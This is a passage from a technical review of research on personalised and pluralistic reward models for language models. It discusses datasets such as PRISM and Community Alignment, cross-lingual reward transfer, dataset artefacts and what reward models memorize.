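On Community Alignment, the full model was about three points more accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from, but removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each, and with no penalty on the deviations. For 60 new users, learning a personal deviation was never more accurate than using the common reward. With five comparisons per user, it was 1.2 points less accurate because the deviation fitted noise.

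A result like this could mean that the method can't find personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with known differences. They first created 60 artificial users who often wanted opposite things. The common reward predicted these users' choices only 52% of the time, while personal rewards were right 91% of the time. They then divided PRISM's users into two groups and altered the data to give the groups opposite preferences. Separate rewards raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with as few comparisons as PRISM contains, though it might miss weaker ones or ones that the reward model's features don't capture. It matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences, even though the differences between them were large.

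Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for LoRe, one of the main methods in this area. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers confirmed the error. High published accuracies for personalised reward models therefore need checking against a common reward model trained on the same corrected data.

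The results of Lee and colleagues are similar to those of Eldagla and colleagues. On PRISM, one finds a gain of 1.7 points and the other finds none, but they used different base models and divided the data differently. Both find large gains on data with differences deliberately built in, and small gains or none on data from people's own choices.

People who agree about which answer is better may still differ in how much better they think it is. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep one reward and let the strength of preference vary:

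$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\sigma\big(b\,(r(x,A)-r(x,B))\big)\Big], \qquad b > 0.$$

Here $b$ is large for a person who nearly always picks the better answer and small for one who is almost indifferent. Training estimates how $b$ varies and needs no information about groups. On PRISM, this increased the average margin by which the trained model favoured people's chosen answers when each demographic group counted equally, but the average over all comparisons stayed about the same. The margin is a difference in log probabilities, so it can grow without the model getting more choices right. Because $b$ is always positive, everyone in the model prefers the same answer. The model can describe one group that strongly prefers detail and another that barely does, but not a third that prefers brevity.

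## Whether people in different populations prefer different answers

Personalised reward models may gain so little accuracy in predicting people's own choices because people mostly want the same answers, or because preference datasets seldom include answers that would divide people with different values. Telling these explanations apart requires many people from different populations to judge the same answers, including some that clearly express different values.

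### A survey in five countries

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four answers to each. Participants usually read the prompts in their national language, but half of those in India read them in English.

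One of the four was a default answer, which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's language models, wrote when asked for two or three sentences. The same model wrote the other three to express different values. Two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

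- Traditional values stress religion, family, authority and national pride, while secular-rational values stress reason and are more open to social change.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

A pilot with about 200 people in each country had suggested that these two dimensions divide opinion about chatbot answers more than individualism or gender roles do.

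On each dimension, choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, the balanced answer as 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer as 0. A person's score was the average over their choices, excluding times they picked the default.

In all five countries, the scores formed a single peak near the balanced answer, with a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. This similarity is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries in the original survey. That survey, however, includes questions about God, abortion and national pride, and Meta's researchers suspect that the countries look similar here because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

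The similarity between countries is better established than the variation within them, because each person's score is based on very few choices. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about 14 of them concerned the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if the prompts were split evenly. Excluding the default choices leaves about three per dimension for a typical American and four or five for a typical Indian.

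If everyone picked at random among the three value-laden answers, and three choices counted on each dimension, the scores would still peak at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and people would still fall into all four combinations. So the spread could come from lasting differences between people, from chance, or from both. Checking whether the people who chose traditional answers to half the prompts also chose them for the other half would help separate the two. The comparison between countries is more reliable because averaging over 3,000 people removes nearly all of the random noise.

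### Twenty-one models with similar values

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. They used GPT-4o to label which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. For the answers that people had seen, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They mostly stayed there in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about removing economic barriers and saving time in Hindi.

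The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. Random choices would give a similar share. If people made three random choices per dimension and the threshold were 0.5, 63% would reach it on a given dimension and 40% on both. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about people's preferences, and it doesn't show that the models ignore the values of the other 59%. The evidence that the models resemble one another is much stronger, since it comes from 20 answers by every model to every prompt.

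### How often people chose the default

The main analysis leaves out the default answer, which was the most popular. People picked it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. In the US, the other three answers averaged 13% each.

There was good reason to leave out the default, because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave one end of the dimension two candidates and the other end only one. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. The scores for traditional and secular-rational values stayed balanced.

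But because they leave out the default answer, the main results describe only which values people favoured when they passed it over, which Americans did in just 39% of their choices. For everyday prompts, Americans chose the default, which was written without any particular values in mind, more often than the three value-laden answers combined. A single reward model that always ranked the default first would agree with 61% of American choices.

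The same reward model would match only 35% of Indian choices. This gap of 26 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error, and it doesn't appear in the analysis of value scores. Differences in values might explain it, or translation might, because the language model wrote every answer in English and professional translators translated them into the other languages. Careless answering would also move the rate towards 25%. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

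### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Developers usually get the answers for a preference dataset by independently sampling several from one model or a few models. If the answers all express the same values, people's choices between them can't show whether those people hold different values.

The earlier model of common features with personal weights shows why. Let $v(y)$ measure how religious an answer is, and let $w_u$ be the weight that person $u$ gives to this. If two answers are otherwise equally good,

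$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_u\,(v(A) - v(B))\big).$$

Suppose somebody writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Answer $A$ offers comfort from faith, answer $B$ is secular, and the difference between them is 1. A person with a weight of $+2$ then picks $A$ 88% of the time, and a person with a weight of $-2$ picks it 12% of the time. If both answers are secular, the difference is zero and both people pick $A$ half the time. We would learn nothing about $w_u$ from a million more comparisons of this second kind.

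Meta's researchers measured how often a set of four sampled answers contained at least one expressing a given value. On average across the models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. If every prompt were alike, each answer would have a 4% chance of being traditional. A set of eight answers would then include a traditional one only 28% of the time, and reaching 60% would take about 23 answers. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

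To fix this, the researchers had one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the researchers named neither in the instruction.

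They then tested how this affects training, using PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from one model. For each set, GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always preferred a particular value. They trained a language model on GPT-4o's choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with Direct Preference Optimization, where 50% means no change.

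| Preferred value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The simulated annotator had a clear preference and the same judge did the testing, so inconsistent human annotators can't explain the weak results in the first two columns. The answers gave the model too little information about that preference during training. Adding 20 more models helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for varied answers. But when the researchers put ten example answers in the prompt instead of training the model, deliberately different answers did worse than PRISM's originals at teaching the 8B model survival values (42.8% against 49.4%).

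These results weaken one argument for a shared reward, which is that different groups choose similarly in ordinary preference datasets. The groups may agree, or they may never have seen answers they would disagree about. Showing people deliberately different answers reveals disagreements that could arise, but some of these are over answers a chatbot would rarely give, so this method doesn't measure how often people disagree in ordinary use.

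### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta's researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different answers and a default. The researchers told them to follow their own opinions, whereas annotators for many datasets are given criteria to apply. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so developers can see how opinions divide on each prompt.

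The dataset probably still misses some of the sharpest disagreements. Annotators could raise any subject in their own prompts, but nobody else judged the answers to those prompts. The prompts whose answers many people judged came from a prepared list, and the researchers had instructed the model that drafted it to avoid politics, health and human rights.

The annotators are also less varied than one might expect from five countries. Everyone needed some English to follow the instructions, and 77% of the Americans had completed a degree or gone on to graduate study. The researchers tried to match the education, age, gender and ethnicity of each country's generative AI users, but education was the hardest to balance. They created a smaller group of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

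### What PRISM found on contested subjects

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers the subjects that Community Alignment's prepared prompts avoid. Researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers through an online platform for paid studies in late 2023. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message in about 50 words or fewer, and the person rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

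Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave them similar ratings. Participants disagreed more about how important it is for a model to reflect the user's own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

People from different groups also tended to raise somewhat different subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. The researchers tested for associations between personal characteristics and subjects, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Even so, most clusters of similar prompts came from people about as diverse as a random sample. For example, seven religious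 and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. The researchers found that people's preferences still differed on such near-identical prompts, but each person rated freshly generated answers, so differences in the answers could partly explain this.

The same limitation affects the rankings of models. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, with no clear winner among the top ten models. Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. A difference in rankings between two groups could therefore come from what they talked about rather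 than from different tastes.

The researchers also tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. When 100 randomly drawn men from the US sample chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else than when 100 people from the whole sample chose. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the US sample tended to go up, but the rating among non-white participants went down. The average hid the minority's loss, as it did in the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues.

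The most popular model in the US sample got the highest rating in 45% of the conversations where it appeared. The researchers conclude that one model shouldn't be expected to satisfy a whole population. That may be right, but the 45% doesn't establish it. With four models, an average one would come first about 25% of the time. The best model can also lose because it writes a poor answer to a particular prompt, so even people with identical tastes would choose different models in different conversations.

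### Countries or social groups

If preferences do differ, developers need to know which groups to compare. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined this with the European Social Survey, using answers to 47 questions from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions to ten commercial language models and measured how close each person was to each model. If person $p$ gave answer $a_p$ to a question with $R$ options and the model gave $a_m$, the score for that question was

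$$1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}.$$

They averaged this over the questions that every model answered. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in these scores as 15 personal characteristics together, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and these characteristics combined explained considerably more than either did alone. The models were closest to richer and better-educated people and to people in Western European countries.

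The score measures how far people's answers are from a model's, not how far they are from each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and 5 both score 0.6, even though their answers are as far apart as possible. Country could therefore explain people's agreement with a model better or worse than it explains their agreement with each other.

Wightman and colleagues also describe a dispute among survey researchers. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations matter more than demographic groups. Both could be right. If country explained 10% of the variation in a value and no demographic characteristic explained more than 3%, country would be the best single predictor, but 90% of the variation would still lie within countries. A separate reward model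 for each country would then miss most of the differences between people.

Survey answers also may not reliably predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The national differences in the World Values Survey largely disappeared when people chose between chatbot answers to Meta's everyday prompts. Whether populations prefer different answers seems to depend heavily on the prompts' topics.

### Reward models that work across languages

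Two studies from 2024 give some of the best evidence for agreement, though both used models much smaller than today's. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve a language model's answers in another. They did this for summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and for open-ended conversation from the OASST1 dataset in English, Spanish and Russian.

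Using a reward model trained in one language to improve a model in another generally worked. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time. A larger set of tests used the reward model to choose the best of several summaries, in all 30 pairings of two different languages. An AI judge preferred the chosen summary to the original model's 58.8% of the time on average. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model can learn to favour particular words in its own language, which a model writing in another language can't exploit.

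The judgments came from people who speak different languages. Their preferences must have something in common for a reward model to transfer between languages, but they don't have to agree closely. Wu and colleagues report that two people judging the same summary agreed 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish, and they cite rates of 63% and 66% for conversation. If every judgment divided people in the same proportion $p$ to $1-p$, two people chosen at random would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A rate of 63% then corresponds to a split of about 75 to 25. A reward model can transfer by predicting what the 75% prefer in each language, even if the other 25% have consistent preferences of their own.

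Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested reward models in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They machine-translated 86,000 comparisons from English datasets and trained separate reward models on the English and translated versions. On translated tests of conversation, safety and reasoning, the English models were more accurate on average than the models trained on translations in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The largest differences were in reasoning, at up to 26.7 points in Chinese. But on the easier conversation test in Chinese, the English models were 11 to 14 points less accurate.

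This is good evidence that a reward model can apply what it has learned in one language to another, but not that speakers of those languages agree. All the training choices and test labels came from the English datasets, so the comparison didn't include the preferences of Korean readers, for example. According to Hong and colleagues, training on English worked better because it disturbed the language model's existing knowledge of other languages less than training on translations did.

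The study by Wu and colleagues does use separate human judgments, but mostly of summaries. People with opposed values can want the same things from a summary, such as accuracy and clear writing. Suppose two groups value an answer's quality $q$ equally but have opposite views on how religious it should be:

$$r_1 = 2q + v, \qquad r_2 = 2q - v.$$

Two summaries of a news article may differ in quality but not in $v$, so a reward model trained on the first group ranks them correctly for the second. But two equally well-written answers to "Does God exist?" may differ only in $v$, and the same model then always ranks them the wrong way round for the second group. Its success on summaries therefore doesn't show whether the groups agree about religion. Wu and colleagues assume that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish, but acknowledge that people may judge answers differently across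 languages when a task depends on culture.

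## Whether differences between datasets are differences in values

Two preference datasets can produce different reward models even if the people who made the choices hold the same values. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a dataset into three steps. Somebody writes a prompt $x$, usually a language model writes the answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and somebody makes a choice $c$:

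$$P(x, y_A, y_B, c) = P(x)\;P(y_A, y_B \mid x)\;P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B).$$

The last term depends on the annotators' values, but also on their instructions, how developers recruited them, and the format of their answers. The first two terms can change what a reward model learns too.

Suppose everyone has the same reward, which is twice an answer's accuracy minus half its length. In one dataset, the longer answer is always one unit longer and one unit more accurate, so 82% of choices go to it. In another, the extra unit of length is just padding, so only 38% of choices go to the longer answer. A reward model that can detect length but not accuracy gives length a weight of $+1.5$ in the first dataset and $-0.5$ in the second. Zeng and colleagues' decomposition, with the datasets weighted equally, would split these into a shared weight of $+0.5$ and deviations of $+1$ and $-1$, even though everyone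 has the same reward.

The label format can have a similar effect. PRISM's participants rated every answer, so developers can compare any two. Community Alignment's annotators only picked the best of four, so developers can't tell how they would rank the other three. In the earlier population, 60% rank three answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and 40% rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$. If everyone compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts $y_2$ first. If everyone only picks a favourite, and developers count it as beating the other two, then $y_1$ wins 60% of its comparisons with $y_2$, and $y_3$ never wins. The fit then puts $y_1$ first, 0.41 above $y_2$, even though the people, prompts and answers are the same.

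Isolating differences in values requires different people to judge the same answers to the same prompts, with the same instructions and format. Suppose annotators choose the more formal answer 70% of the time in one dataset and 50% in another. If the second group judged the first dataset's answers and also chose the formal one 70% of the time, the gap would come from the materials; if they still chose it 50% of the time, it would come from the people. Separately collected datasets don't include this test. Meta's five-country survey came close, except that its materials were translated, and found similar value scores across countries.

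### Which features win in each dataset

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding what annotators in a dataset prefer, without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they convert both answers to lists of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input using only a few features at a time, reduces these differences to 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words, and a smaller model checks the descriptions on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

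These features recover about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The table shows some of them for five datasets. HH-RLHF combines Helpful and Harmless, LMArena contains votes by Arena's users, and in the Reddit data the preferred comment is the one with more upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 points |
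| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
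| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets directly by using a language model to check 10,000 comparisons from each for twelve general features. Direct answers and structured formatting tended to win across datasets, but other features had opposite effects from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt more than any other feature in PRISM. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

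This is good evidence that pooling these datasets gives a reward model contradictory signals, but much weaker evidence that their annotators have opposed values, because the prompts differ. The same person can enjoy a joke under a light-hearted Reddit post and dislike one in reply to a serious question. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where *WorldPM* found that reward models generalise best. The datasets may therefore have more in common than these features suggest.

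The sustainability result shows how misleading a feature can be. Community Alignment's annotators seem to dislike sustainability strongly, yet 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the person had asked. The model that wrote the answers had instructions to vary the values in them, which may be why it brought the subject up so often. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability even in answers to people who ask about it.

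Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but the answers they saw varied in different ways. PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend something luxurious or cheap. The researchers attribute this to how the answers were produced. PRISM used 21 models, while Community Alignment used one model asked for variety.

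The sharpest conflict is over refusals. Harmless's crowdworkers were looking for harm, whereas Arena's users vote for whichever answer they like, often after writing the request themselves. Someone who asks for toxic content probably wants to receive it. A reward model trained on LMArena picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the labels of 1,000 comparisons in which one answer refused and the other was unsafe raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. So a large deviation can depend on a small part of a dataset. (Reversing the labels also replaces the voters' preferences with the developers', which may be right for safety but doesn't reveal a preference they share.)

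Comparing people within one dataset removes several of these confounds. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varies between annotators. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. That estimate assumes the strength of the preference follows a bell curve across annotators, which builds in some dissent. Still, learning this one preference for each person slightly improved predictions on conversations the model hadn't seen, so at least some of the variation is real. However, annotators mostly wrote their own prompts, so differences between them may partly reflect differences in what they asked.

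### Separating the answers from the choices

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied one measure to three of these datasets. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer validated the user's claims, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred answer was more validating than the other. The last column, which excludes ties, is calculated from their figures.

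| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | More validating, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers measure the preference for validation by subtracting the third figure from the first, which gives 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena disappears when ties are excluded. The two datasets' annotators favoured the validating answer equally often when the answers differed in how validating they were, but fewer pairs differed in Chatbot Arena. Ties explain only part of the smaller figure in Community Alignment, where annotators also favoured the validating answer less often when the answers differed.

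The remaining difference could still come from the prompts. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but $-2.3$ in Community Alignment. The users in the two datasets had made different claims, so this gap may not reflect a disagreement about flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point to the annotators' roles. Arena's voters pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values because that was the project's subject.

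### What reward models memorize

A reward model may learn such features of how a dataset was collected instead of its annotators' preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, whose annotators were in the US and India. They trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with each comparison appearing in 20 of them. They kept each person's comparisons together, so a model that wasn't trained on one of them wasn't trained on any of them.

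Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the difference that seeing a comparison makes to the probability a reward model gives to the right choice:

$$\mathrm{mem} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{seen}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{unseen}\big].$$

If models trained on a comparison give the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and models not trained on it give 0.3, memorization is the difference, 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, memorization is only 0.02, because the choice can be predicted almost as well from other people's comparisons.

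Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the results from 84 features of the answers, such as length, emotion and politeness, and from information recorded in the datasets. To find out which features mattered, they used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution, though only the relative sizes are meaningful.

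| Features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community Alignment, seen | Community Alignment, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Annotator's characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

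In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models wrote the answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but they evidently recognized their styles. When a person rejected an answer from a generally popular model, the reward models did badly on unseen comparisons and much less badly on those they had seen in training. So they learned which models people tend to like and memorized the exceptions.

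This shortcut is partly right, since the reward models ranked the 21 language models much as people did, and some of those models probably do write better answers. But it can't help in a dataset like Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers, and it could mislead when an unfamiliar model writes a good answer in an unpopular style. A reward model trained on PRISM might then fail on another dataset even if both sets of annotators wanted the same things.

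In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people who had at most completed secondary school. Almost all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education, so the gap may not mean that less educated people have different preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found no clear difference in these people's English or the subjects they discussed, and concluded that the models had picked up on the recruitment wave.

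The data can hardly separate the effect of education from that of recruitment. Of about 770 annotators, only around 15 were less educated people from the first wave and around 8 were more educated people from the second. The rest were more educated people from the first wave or less educated people from the second. The gap could reflect education, something about how the second wave worked, or both. Developers who fitted a separate reward model to less educated annotators would also be fitting it to the second wave.

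Length and compliance mattered about twice as much for comparisons the reward models hadn't seen as for ones they had. On unseen comparisons, the models tended to favour the longer, more complex answer and the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorize cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In the PRISM comparisons with the most memorization, the preferred answer was often very short, sometimes a single word. The models did moderately well on some comparisons whether or not they had seen them, and these often included answers that took sides on political subjects. People's choices there may depend on their own politics, which a single shared reward model can't take into account.

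The models also memorized clear preferences more than close ones. In the PRISM experiment, this was partly because the training loss favored larger reward differences where people's ratings were further apart. But the same pattern appears in Community Alignment, which has no such ratings.

These results come from small reward models, based on Llama-3.2-1B. A reduced test with a 3-billion-parameter version gave similar results, but reward models in current use are often much larger. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy was highest after one, so a normally trained model would probably memorize less. Only five models hadn't been trained on any given comparison, so the estimates for unseen choices are noisy. The SHAP values show which features are associated with good or bad predictions, not which features the reward models use.

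Verhoeven and colleagues also tried Movva and colleagues' method for finding features, but had difficulty reproducing the published ones. Many of the features they found had nearly identical descriptions. Movva and colleagues had obtained similar features with a different text representation and with a different random seed, but they checked this only on HH-RLHF. The individual features in their tables are therefore less certain than the contrasts between datasets on the twelve general features, which don't depend on the autoencoder reproducing the same features.

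### Different choices from the same principles

People who accept the same principles still have to decide how to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are tired and can't concentrate. An annotator might want the answer to be accurate, refer the person to an expert and avoid alarming them. A list of possible diseases could be accurate but frightening, while "just relax" is reassuring but may be bad advice. Which answer the annotator prefers depends on how they rank the three principles.

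To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgments about safety. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

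For conflicts, they gave each principle $c$ a priority $w_c$ and fitted

$$P(\text{the annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'}).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to principles instead of answers. Reward models trained on people's choices could learn priorities close to those people's own, which supports the idea that a reward model can capture how a group balances its principles. But the priorities describe a whole dataset, so they could also be a compromise between annotators who rank the principles differently.

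Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if the principles agree on which response is better and the choice goes against them. Where the principles agreed, people made arbitrary choices in 28.9% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Three reward models did so in 21–23% of these comparisons in HH-RLHF, less often than the people whose choices they were trained on, perhaps because training averaged out some of the people's random mistakes.

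HH-RLHF's annotators never received these 21 principles, so the gap between 28.9% and 14.4% doesn't mean that they cared less about them. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time.

PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators judged the same pairs of answers for both helpfulness and safety. Their choices went against the agreed principles 20.0% of the time for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. A developer who received the two sets of labels as separate datasets, without the questions, might attribute the gap to different populations rather than to the different questions.

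A choice also may not reveal the annotator's reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison from HelpSteer2 in which a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". Both answers ask what this means, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A reward model could learn from this that detail is better, but the annotator wrote that the shorter answer sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Another annotator could prefer the longer answer for its detail, and the two would then disagree about a short, friendly answer.

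Bell and colleagues also counted how often certain themes appear in what people wrote for HelpSteer2 and PRISM. Each figure is the share of records that contain at least one keyword for the theme.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

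The sevenfold difference in mentions of tone between PRISM and HelpSteer2 could arise even if the same people had written both sets of texts. The HelpSteer2 texts explain why someone preferred one particular answer to another, while the PRISM texts describe how people think AI should behave in general, before they had talked to any of the models. Someone comparing two polite answers has no reason to mention politeness. Bell and colleagues make the same point about safety, which rarely comes up when people compare answers from models that are already fairly safe.

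### Consequences for shared and separate rewards

A single shared reward may capture an artefact common to the datasets rather than a shared value. Formatting is among the features above that are preferred across datasets, and reward models rely on length when scoring new comparisons. A model that learned little more than "prefer the longer, tidier answer" could therefore do better than chance on several datasets, much as the reward models of Zeng and colleagues did. MORE wouldn't remove this preference, because it cancels only the parts of the gradients on which datasets conflict.

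Longer answers often contain more of what people want, so a preference for them isn't always an artefact. In the example at the start of this section, people chose the longer answer 82% of the time because it was more accurate, although they would have liked it to be shorter. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers can test a shared reward on answers of equal length, or on comparisons where people preferred the shorter one. If the reward still predicts choices in a new dataset, it has learned something besides length.

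Using separate rewards may preserve differences that come from how developers collected the data. If a "group" is only a recruitment wave, a max-min policy would give special protection to that wave's peculiarities. When datasets differ because annotators received different instructions, as with Helpful and Harmless, it may be better to give one reward model the relevant instruction as input than to treat the two sets of annotators as populations with different values.

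Developers can check for some of these effects by holding back all the answers from one language model, or from one recruitment wave of annotators, and testing the reward model on them. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. To find out whether the annotators themselves differ, developers can have annotators from both datasets judge the same comparisons under the same instructions. If 70% of one group and 60% of the other chose a given answer, independent judgments from 500 people in each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of about three percentage points. This costs little compared with collecting a full dataset, and it could prevent developers from building a separate reward model for a difference that doesn't exist.

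## What comparisons can reveal about a shared reward

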